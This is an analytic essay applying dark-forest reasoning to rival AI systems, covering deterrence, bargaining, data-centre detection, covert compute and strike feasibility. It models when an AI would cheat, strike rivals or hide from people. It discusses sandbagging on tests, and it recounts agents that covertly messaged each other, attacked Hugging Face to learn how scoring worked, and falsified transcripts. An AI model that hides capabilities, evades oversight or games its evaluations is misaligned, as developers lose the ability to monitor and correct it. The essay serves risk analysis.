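A rival's growth is also dangerous only relative to one's own. If two systems both double every 3.6 months, the weaker one never catches up unless it starts growing faster or makes a sudden jump. This is why Ou's version of the technological explosion gives growth a random part, whose size depends on how long a rival goes unchecked. *Dark Forest Theory* gives a limit for the case where the random part averages zero: the chance γ that a peaceful rival becomes a lethal threat between two checks is at most σ²/c². σ² is the variance of the random part over that interval, and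 c is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the lethal level and the level the rival would reach without surprises.

Suppose the lethal level is five times the expected one, so that c is about 1.6, and the variance builds up at 0.1 a year. Then γ could be as high as 33% if 8.5 years pass between checks, but at most 1% if three months pass. If 5% of rivals are already hostile, the base threat could reach 36% with the long interval but only 6% with the short one. When strikes succeed 70% of the time, the striking threshold is about 30%, so the long interval could make restraint unstable. Rivals on Earth can check on each other far more often than civilizations around different stars can, although the benefit depends on whether the checks would detect a jump.

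Short distances also remove one reason not to attack. Kuusela and Roy recount the objection that an interstellar target could be stronger than its attacker by the time the attack arrives. Even at the speed of light, a strike on Proxima takes 4.25 years, or about 14 doublings at METR's rate. A digital strike on Earth can arrive in a tenth of a second. The attacker still has to find the target and understand its defences, but it does not have to guess how strong the target will be when the strike arrives.

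For AI developers, the more relevant interval may be one system's head start over the next. In a 2023 draft, *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a first AI that starts preparing an attack as soon as it can and a second that starts preparing its defence later. The attack wins if it takes less time to prepare than the second AI's lag plus its defence preparation time. If the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 5, a rival that is 20 days behind will be ready on day 25 and survive, while a rival that is 60 days behind will be too late. The model assumes that the first AI wants to attack, so it does not justify pre-emption, but it shows how months of lag can matter on a planet where messages take a fraction of a second.

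### When repeated dealings make restraint pay

Suppose two AIs agree to leave each other's computers alone. While both keep the agreement, each gains w per unit of time. If one breaks it, that AI gains at rate g until the other notices. The other then attacks in return, and after that each gains only at rate d. Each AI is tempted to cheat because g is larger than w, but cheating is later punished because d is smaller than w.

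How much the punishment deters depends on the discount rate, the rate at which later gains lose weight. An AI may discount the future because it is impatient or because it expects to be gone. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

discount rate × delay ≤ log((g − d)/(g − w)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With payoffs of 3 for g, 2 for w and 1 for d, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a standoff between humans and AIs with payoffs of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000, which give the same limit.

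Even in space, this condition does not rule out cooperation. An agent that discounts the future at 5% a year could keep an agreement with Proxima, since 0.05 times the round-trip delay of 8.5 years is about 0.43. At a distance of a hundred light-years, its discount rate would have to be below 0.35% a year. Ou notes that a civilization with a long enough horizon partly escapes the argument from delay. On Earth, if the delay were 0.2 seconds, only an agent that expected to last less than a third of a second would fail to meet the condition.

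But the delay that matters is the time the victim takes to notice the breach and respond. In space, this is at least the time light takes to carry the news, while on Earth it can be millions of times longer than the signal's travel time. An AI might copy a rival's files, tamper with its training data or plant a weakness in software that both use, and these attacks need not cause visible trouble for weeks.

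Suppose two AIs each expect to be replaced in about three months, a discount rate of 4 a year, and each needs three months to notice a breach. They fail the test despite sharing a planet, because 4 times a quarter of a year is 1, which is above 0.69. Over its expected life, each would gain about 0.57 by breaking the agreement and 0.50 by keeping it. With these payoffs, the agreement holds only if each AI detects cheating within 69% of the cheater's expected remaining life, or about nine weeks here.

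Three months may be too short an estimate of how long an AI would expect to last. Anthropic did release Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra points out, and Salib and Goldstein observe that software companies routinely retire older versions. But companies do not switch off an old model as soon as they release a new one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced in January 2026, 20 months later, that it was retiring the model from ChatGPT. For an AI that expected to last 20 months, cheating would become worthwhile only if a breach could go unnoticed for almost 14 months.

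An AI that cares more about a goal than about its own existence may look even further ahead. If each successor has a 90% chance of pursuing the same goal, only one replacement in ten ends that pursuit. The discount rate then falls from 4 a year to 0.4, and the permitted delay rises from nine weeks to about 21 months. Expecting a like-minded successor therefore makes agreements easier to keep and weakens the motive to strike. An AI that expects a successor with different goals lacks both of these reasons for restraint.

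False alarms shorten the permitted delay. If one mistaken accusation ends the agreement for good, the rate of such mistakes adds to the discount rate in the formula. For the AI that expects to last 20 months, one false alarm a year cuts the permitted delay from 14 months to about five. Rivals therefore need to detect cheating quickly and with few false alarms. They could also use a milder punishment, such as suspending the agreement for a month, although this would deter less.

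All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Under Ou's condition, an attacked rival strikes back in every later round, which a destroyed AI cannot do. Repeated dealings can therefore deter theft and sabotage much more reliably than attempted annihilation. Salib and Goldstein see the same problem with a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that humans and AIs can make many small trades. Each trade would benefit both parties, and an attacker would lose all future trades.

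The same reasoning can apply between two AIs. In the earlier example with a striking threshold of 30%, the threshold rises to about 48% if a fifth of what each AI achieves comes from trade with the other and any attack ends that trade. Restraint becomes risk-dominant once trade accounts for more than 28% of what each achieves, even with a base threat of 10%. But two nearly identical systems may have little to offer each other. They would have to specialize, or control different resources, for trade to matter this much.

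### Conflict at machine speed

A system that thinks much faster than a person might experience Earth's short communication delays as long ones. At a million times human speed, it could do more than two days' worth of human thinking while waiting 0.2 seconds for a reply. Exchanging messages across Earth might therefore seem as slow to it as exchanging them across the galaxy would seem to us.

The repeated-dealings condition gives a partial answer. If an AI measures time by its own thoughts, its wait for a reply becomes a million times longer, but so does its expected life, so the product of discount rate and delay stays the same. Thinking speed would change the result only if replacement or growth sped up too. A rival would have to double its capability every seven milliseconds to fit 28 doublings into 0.2 seconds. An AI might improve some of its software quickly, but new chips and power stations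 will not arrive that fast.

Speed is a more serious problem for the people who would need to intervene. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows what automated systems can do in a few minutes, even when none is designed to cause harm. In a joint report that year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to a fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The price of the contract fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

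An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but long enough to break the loop. People controlled this market in the sense that they had decided beforehand when trading should stop. Rival AIs might have similar safeguards, such as a rule that no system may answer a suspected attack until a fixed time has passed. The rule would be hard to keep if waiting could get a system destroyed. Nor could anyone undo a successful strike the way the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades.

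A conflict between large AI models would probably run over seconds, minutes or days, depending on how much each had prepared. Even seconds would be too few for a person to work out whether an alarm is genuine. Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, but that is too fast for a large model. Its reasoning takes many steps, and in one nanosecond a signal travels only about 20 centimetres through fibre, which is not far enough to cross a data centre.

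### Whether rivals can understand and predict each other

Quick messages help only if the other side understands them. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) base their case for danger in space on the difficulty of translation. They draw on the philosophical view that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. Someone learning an unknown language has to watch its speakers and interact with them, for example by pointing at things and seeing how they respond. Two civilizations that exchange only radio signals over many years have no shared context, so Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that the signals would carry no meaning. Unable to communicate, each civilization might make the risk-dominant choice and attack.

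AI systems do not face this problem, because developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing and they already talk to each other in human languages. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, describes Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to share information and advice. Many of its exchanges were genuine, but some of the supposed agents turned out to be people. A shared language makes messages easy to understand, but it also makes senders easy to impersonate. Cryptographic signatures can show that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder is telling the truth.

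AI models also resemble each other in ways that no two civilizations in Liu's novel do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model that can identify its own blind spots may therefore have some idea of another's.

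An AI can learn a lot about a rival without knowing what it will do in a crisis. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations. Each model predicted itself better than other models trained on records of its behaviour, which suggests that it had some knowledge of itself that outsiders did not get from those records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues that nobody should expect to predict the behaviour of complex systems reliably across contexts, especially once they can tell when someone is evaluating them. A rival AI would have good reason to behave better during a test than in a fight.

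Similarity between rival AIs has mixed effects on accidental war. Suppose that each of two AIs has a 5% chance of mistaking a power failure for an attack, and that one mistake is enough to start a war. If their mistakes are independent, war breaks out 9.75% of the time. If they are exact copies and see the same evidence, they make the same mistakes, and war breaks out 5% of the time. But when the copies do make the mistake, both are sure that they are under attack, and neither can calm the other down.

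### Signals a hostile AI would not send

A hostile AI can send friendly messages too, so a peaceful one may need a costly signal, which is an action worth taking for a peaceful AI but not for a hostile one. *Dark Forest Theory* gives the exact condition under which such a signal separates the two in a simple case with two types of AI. A peaceful AI must lose no more by sending the signal than being trusted is worth, and a hostile AI must lose at least that much.

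Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to an AI, whether it is peaceful or hostile, and that it can hand over its spare processors to a neutral operator. A peaceful AI would lose 4, because some of its work would slow down. A hostile AI would lose 15, because it needs those processors for an attack. Only the peaceful AI will hand them over, so a rival can use the choice to tell the two types apart. If the hostile AI could attack just as well without the processors and would lose only 6, it would hand them over too, and the rival would learn nothing. Paying a large sum of money would probably be a poor signal, because it would cost both types about the same, and the AI's owner might pay instead.

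A hostile AI may also gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one would. If a strike is more likely to succeed against an unsuspecting rival, deceiving that rival could be worth 20 to the hostile AI, and a loss of 15 would no longer deter it. Growth also makes such a signal temporary. An AI that gave up half its capability and then doubled what remained in 3.6 months would be back where it started, so it would have to keep repeating the signal or accept a lasting restriction that others could check. Rival AIs might also build trust by inspecting each other's code, if each can establish that the code it inspects is the code the other is running.

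Imperfect signals still help rivals judge each other's intent. Suppose 90% of peaceful AIs and 20% of hostile ones send a particular signal, and one AI in ten is hostile. After receiving the signal, a rival should lower its estimate of the chance that the sender is hostile from 10% to about 2.4%.

Cutting the base threat from 10% to 2.4% does little to prevent pre-emption. It raises the strike success rate at which striking becomes risk-dominant from 45% to about 49%, and removing the threat altogether raises it only to 50%. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, two AIs that know each other to be peaceful may still attack, because each fears that the other will panic. To prevent this, they need assurance about what the other will do as well as what it wants.

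Fast communication helps when both AIs prefer peace and each knows this about the other. A promise to hold fire is then easier to believe, because neither gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps its word. They can also repeat the promise during a crisis and explain an ambiguous event while it is happening, whereas civilizations a hundred light-years apart would receive the explanation a century late. But speed alone does not create trust, as the attacks in Kuusela and Roy's delay-free simulation showed.

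### Why bargaining can still fail

Goldstein explains why two rivals that understand each other might fight instead of making a deal, even though fighting destroys things that both could have used. His paper, which is about war between AI systems and humanity, uses a bargaining model that political scientists developed for wars between states. Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

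If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division of 1 can give both that much. With a fifth of the resources at risk, bargaining breaks down whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are opaque, there is no record of past wars to learn from, and either side may bluff.

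Some of his reasons are weaker when both sides are AIs. He expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence differently and to work on different time scales. He also thinks they would struggle to agree on limits to a war, because AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in exchange for AIs sparing theirs. Two AI systems may analyse evidence in similar ways and work at similar speeds, and they have similar things to protect, so they might agree to leave each other's backups alone. Opacity is harder to avoid. A developer may be unable to say what its own model can do, and it has commercial reasons to hide what it does know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed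 up other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An outside inspector may therefore be able to reassure a company's rivals without revealing its methods, provided that the rivals trust the inspector.

Even perfect information does not guarantee a deal if power is about to shift. Suppose a leading AI has a 70% chance of winning a war today but expects only a 30% chance after one period. The disputed resources are worth 1 per period, and a war now would destroy a fifth of them and give the winner the rest from then on. The rising AI can offer concessions today, but it cannot bind itself to repeat them once it is stronger. If the leader values the time after the shift at more than about 1.4 periods, it does better to fight now, even if the rising AI offers it everything in the current period. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*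 describes a similar problem with drawing lots for something indivisible, where the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something already binds it to.

The leader has much less reason to fight when power shifts slowly. If its chance of winning falls by only four percentage points in the next period, the future has to be worth nearly 14 periods before fighting is worthwhile. The rising AI can keep the peace by making a small concession each time. Goldstein cites a similar finding by the political scientist James Fearon, that rational states can often bargain their way through gradual shifts in power. Goldstein fears sudden shifts, and points to abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger and to AI systems that improve themselves. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, also lists power shifts among the causes of conflict between AI agents.

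Salib and Goldstein add that promises lose credibility as capabilities grow. They are discussing humans who promise not to switch off an AI, but much the same problem applies to an AI that is growing more capable and promises to spare a weaker one. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this problem better than people can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that an AI might train itself to keep a commitment and let others verify this with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. An AI could also bind its successors by writing norms for fair bargaining into the document that developers use to specify a model's behaviour, and letting others audit it. These methods would have to survive later updates, so a rival that can inspect an AI today still needs some assurance that the AI's owner will not retrain it next month.

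## What rivals on Earth can and cannot hide

In Liu's novel, a civilization is safe until somebody learns where it is. Anyone who fears an AI rival has to learn where it runs, but also whether it exists, what it can do and what it intends. Outsiders can already locate many of the largest AI systems from public evidence. They have far more trouble judging what those systems can do, and almost no direct way to see what the systems intend. A small copy on ordinary machines may go unnoticed.

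### Whether anything can hide in space

Even in space, hiding may be harder than Liu supposes. Besides Smith's point about telescopes, critics argue that using energy always gives off heat, so a civilization that uses a lot of energy glows in the infrared, even if it lives underground. It can dim the glow by using less energy, but then it gives up much of its power.

Defenders of the dark forest argument reply that an advanced civilization might disguise itself as something natural. They add that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against hunters. Radio is little more than a century old, so even if hunters responded to our signals with an attack at the speed of light, it could have reached us by now only if they were within about 50 light-years. But a large enough telescope could have detected oxygen in Earth's atmosphere for hundreds of millions of years, so this argument about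 survival holds only if hunters ignore living planets until somebody on them builds a transmitter.

### How outsiders find large data centres

Heat makes computers detectable on Earth too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group maps AI data centres. In satellite images, their combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. The generators usually burn diesel, so developers normally need an air-quality permit, and many American local governments put the applications online. The researchers also use news reports. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, spotted newly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

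Epoch AI's map now covers 96 sites, which could together draw 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the map included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. When the map launched in 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The missing capacity is not necessarily secret, because the group concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later. Rivals can also buy this kind of information. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model that also relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

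Epoch AI estimates how much power a site uses by counting and measuring its cooling fans. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, their model gave between 77% and 118% of it, and they expect four estimates in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But when they misidentified the cooling equipment on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips. An error of 40% hardly matters when establishing that a rival exists, but it could matter a lot when judging which of two rivals is ahead.

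Chip sales provide a separate check on hidden facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million were in China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which means many could be in hidden facilities.

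### The chance of finding a covert site

Training a large model in secret would require hiding the use of a great deal of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. It also cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts. That number has surely grown, but a state could still examine such sites one by one. However, a covert site need not use the public grid. A state might supply the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate 100 megawatts or more.

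A state might also hide the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need extensive hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water and might reveal the site. Repairs would be much easier in a mine, and the builders could disguise the construction as mining.

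Dividing the chips among smaller sites may hide them better. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but may miss smaller ones. An operator could spread 130 megawatts over 14 sites, each below that limit. Each site would be harder to find, but there would be 14 of them to find. If searchers have a 10% chance of finding any given site, independent of the others, they have a 77% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is only 2%, that falls to 25%.

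Much smaller clusters are even harder to find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as seven electric kettles. Inspectors can track new chips from the few factories that make them, but they cannot search every building for a cluster this small. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the proposal did not adequately address training spread over many small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous training requires less hardware, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before other controls do.

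Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A stolen or escaped copy might need only a few rented servers, which would look much like any other customer's. It would have no building, permit or conspicuous power demand of its own. Somebody would still have to pay for the servers, and the copy's network traffic could attract attention. The copy would also face a tradeoff similar to the one civilizations face in space, because running on more machines would let it do more at once but make it easier to find.

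### What a visible rival can still hide

Someone who has found a data centre may not know which AI runs there. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a site in Nebraska with 237 megawatts of power for its computers and chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s, but labels Google DeepMind's use of it "speculative". AI companies also rent computing power from one another, often under secret arrangements. Even a complete list of a rival's chips would not show how well the rival uses them.

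A power meter could at least show whether a site is training a model. During training, chips repeat a cycle about once a second, computing at high power and then exchanging results at lower power, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this pattern even as it speeds up or slows down. On simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

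They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

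These are good odds for checking one site, but false alarms add up across many. If inspectors tested 500 sites every day at the 0.1% rate, they would get one false alarm every two days on average. Other machinery with a similar cycle could cause more. Nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre. The inspectors would also need to attach a meter to the site's power supply, which a hostile rival is unlikely to allow, and they could not learn from the rhythm what the finished model can do.

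Testing a model may not reveal its full abilities either, because the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can imitate a weaker one perfectly if it detects every distinction that the weaker one detects. No test of behaviour can then tell the two apart, however good the tester. A tester can catch an imperfect imitation only by asking a question that the two models answer in visibly different ways. The proof covers only evidence from behaviour, so power readings or an examination of the model's internal workings might still expose the deception.

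Weak AIs get some protection if strong ones can pass as weak. In the earlier example, the strong side's strikes work 99% of the time and the weak side's work 10% of the time, so the strong side's striking threshold is 1% if a strike takes almost no resources. Now suppose that one in five apparently weak rivals is a strong one in disguise, and that strikes between strong AIs succeed half the time in either direction. The threshold rises to about 28%, because the strong side may be attacking an equal. But a strong AI also cannot assume that a weak-looking rival is harmless, and weak AIs lose this protection if that fear raises the strong AI's estimate of the danger enough.

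Intentions are harder to observe than strength. A developer can read much of what its own model writes while reasoning, but a rival usually sees only what the model does. An incident in July 2026 showed how much this difference in access matters.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of visibility

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them had accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's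 automatic scoring worked.

These were agents of one company working together, so the incident says nothing directly about whether rival AIs would attack one another. It does test whether people notice a large group of AI agents that is doing something it should not. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) provide these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
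|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an earlier improvised message board. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents in the hacking test, who are again exchanging messages. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After agents overload an internal server, OpenAI finds that they have taken control of it and shuts it down. The leaders responsible for incidents do not learn how significant the messages are. |
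| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it. It does not know which model they used. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
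| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and reports them. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because of the attack, which suggests that both companies are investigating the same incident. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version of a model from the same family, which it had missed earlier. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its monitoring software uses language models to flag suspicious events, and the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to process the attack data, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. From this analysis, it could tell that the attackers were AI agents and reconstruct what they had done, but it could not tell whose agents they were or what their goal was.

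OpenAI owned the agents and the computers they ran on, but did not connect them with the break-in until nine days after it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Monitoring had raised alerts, but the people who received them did not grasp how serious the agents' behaviour was.

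A delay of nine days would not by itself ruin an agreement between AI rivals. In the earlier example of two AIs that each expect to last about three months, the agreement could survive a delay of up to nine weeks in detecting cheating. But a careful rival might take much longer to detect than the Hugging Face agents, because hundreds of them attacked at once and they made no determined effort to stay hidden from OpenAI's security staff.

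Working out the motive required privileged access. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Even so, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had solved their tasks. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A rival would normally have seen the events only from outside, and could easily have mistaken an attempt to cheat on a test for a deliberate attack by OpenAI.

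Agents can also go unnoticed in public. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes how outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts were public, but few people had a reason to read them. The agents had used the wiki in mid-June to share answers to a search task. Their activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, but the company acknowledged the episode only later.

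### Whether states can see enough to deter

States face the same difficulty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) objects that neither the United States nor China can observe the other's progress well enough for such deterrence to work.

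Part of his objection is that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. A better algorithm doesn't need a new building that a satellite could photograph. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report it, or in too many laboratories for them to watch. Spying could also make matters worse, because a state that steals information to measure a rival's progress could use it to catch up.

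A state that overlooks a rival's breakthrough may let that rival gain lasting dominance, while a state that mistakes a harmless project for a threat may start a needless conflict. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistaking this for a rush towards superintelligence.

Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a dangerous push in a given year. Its opponent's intelligence service detects 80% of such pushes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is making a dangerous push is only 30%. If a second service with the same error rates independently confirms the alarm, that chance rises to 77%. But both services might be reacting to the same shipment of chips, in which case the second alarm would add very little.

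As Arnold acknowledges, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate some of these problems. They want states to find ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and they expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less hardware or becomes less centralized. Arnold answers that these tools do not yet exist and might come too late. Still, deterrence does not need perfect detection, because a government considering a secret project has to worry about a 50% chance of exposure if it would mean losing the whole project. But imperfect detection cannot protect a government whose harmless project looks dangerous.

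Since Arnold wrote in August 2025, the share of the world's AI computing covered by public maps has roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger site in China, and power meters could show when a known site is training a model. All this helps states locate their rivals' hardware, but it addresses only part of Arnold's objection, because satellites and meters still could not detect a new algorithm like the one he fears.

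### When hiding is worth its price

Under Ou's condition for silence, hiding is worthwhile only if the danger it averts outweighs everything the AI gives up to hide, including the gains from openness. Suppose that on Earth an open AI has a 0.9 chance of detection and a hidden one 0.3, and that detection adds 0.07 to the risk of destruction. Hiding then lowers that risk by 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042, so what the AI gives up must be worth less than about 4% of the survival value M.

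For most AI systems, that limit allows little hiding. If M is everything an AI expects to achieve from now on, permanently giving up even a tenth of its computing power could reduce M by more than 4%, and the AI would also lose customers. Hiding for a short time sacrifices less. An AI that expects to last 20 months and loses 80% of its output during one month of hiding gives up 4% of M, which is just within the limit.

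The budget depends on how well an AI can hide and what happens to it if someone finds it. In this table, the numbers are illustrative:

| Situation | Chance of detection if open | Chance of detection if hiding | Added risk of destruction once detected | Most that hiding should cost, as a share of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large system in a known data centre | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| System that can move to less conspicuous machines | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 4.2% |
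| Escaped copy that people would try to delete | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 54% |

A large commercial system has almost nothing to gain from hiding its existence, since people would probably find it anyway. An escaped copy's situation is much closer to that of Liu's civilizations. Hiding could be the right choice for it even if that halved what it could achieve, although it would be hiding mainly from people rather than from other AIs.

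A large system might still want to hide its strength, which could mean sacrificing much less. It would keep its chips and most of its customers, and would only have to do somewhat worse on tests its rivals can see. If this lowered the chance that a rival recognized it as a threat from 0.9 to 0.6, and recognition added the same 0.07 to the risk of destruction, the disguise would be worth up to 2.1% of M.

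## Whether one AI could destroy another cheaply and for good

An agent that finds a rival has a reason to strike only if the strike takes few resources and will probably destroy the rival for good. In Liu's novel, a small object moving at almost the speed of light destroys a star and its planets. An AI system may be harder to destroy than a planet, because it can exist in many places at once and people can restart it from a file. How well this protects it depends on how many copies there are and what they have in common.

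### Projectiles near the speed of light

An object of mass m has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ grows without limit as the object's speed approaches c. At 30% of light speed, each kilogram carries about as much energy as a megaton of TNT, according to *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016). *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) gives the energy of a one-tonne projectile at speeds from 10% to 99% of light speed and estimates the total yield of the world's nuclear weapons at 6.5 gigatons. The last column below shows how much warning a target 4.25 light-years away would have after seeing the launch.

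| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy in gigatons of TNT | Compared with all nuclear weapons | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.107 | 1.6% | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.33 | 51% | 4.25 years |
| 75% | 11 | 1.7 times | 17 months |
| 99% | 130.8 | 20 times | 16 days |

A target that misses the launch has much less time. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might spot a large probe moving at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. A planet cannot dodge in that time, because moving the Earth aside by its own radius in 12 hours would take over two billion times the energy in the world's nuclear weapons, and an attacker can predict the planet's orbit far in advance. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) calculates that signals from a vessel moving at 99.9999995% of light speed would arrive only 0.15 seconds before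 it did, and the vessel could steer unpredictably to keep a defender from aiming at it.

Hitting a planet does not necessarily end a civilization, though. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released energy equivalent to roughly 100,000 gigatons of TNT, and matching that would take a projectile of about 760 tonnes at 99% of light speed. A civilization spread over many small habitats that change course at random would be even harder to destroy, because an attacker light-years away would be aiming at where they used to be.

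The cost is uncertain too. *Starship Sails Propelled by Cost-Optimized Directed Energy* (2011) estimates that a laser system for pushing a starship to half the speed of light would cost $114 trillion to build, even with economies of scale. That is about what the world economy produces in a year, and the electricity would cost another $2,500 trillion. But the ship's kinetic energy equals only 12 microseconds of the Sun's output, so a civilization that captured most of its star's light could easily supply it. The strike cost K could therefore be ruinous for a young civilization and trivial for an old one. The projectile also has to survive the trip, and *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) identifies collisions with dust as the main obstacle to such speeds. It adds that the projectile might scatter background radiation in a way that made it visible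 from far off.

Korhonen mainly doubts that an attack would be reliable. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify everything that matters, hit it, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid a response from any third civilization. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is still 18.5%. At 90% it is 34%. Survivors can also rebuild. Korhonen imagines 5,000 of them growing in number by 1% a year, which would bring the population back to seven billion in about 1,400 years. (He gives a little over 700, but that would require 2% growth.) An attacker that wanted safety for millions of years would have failed.

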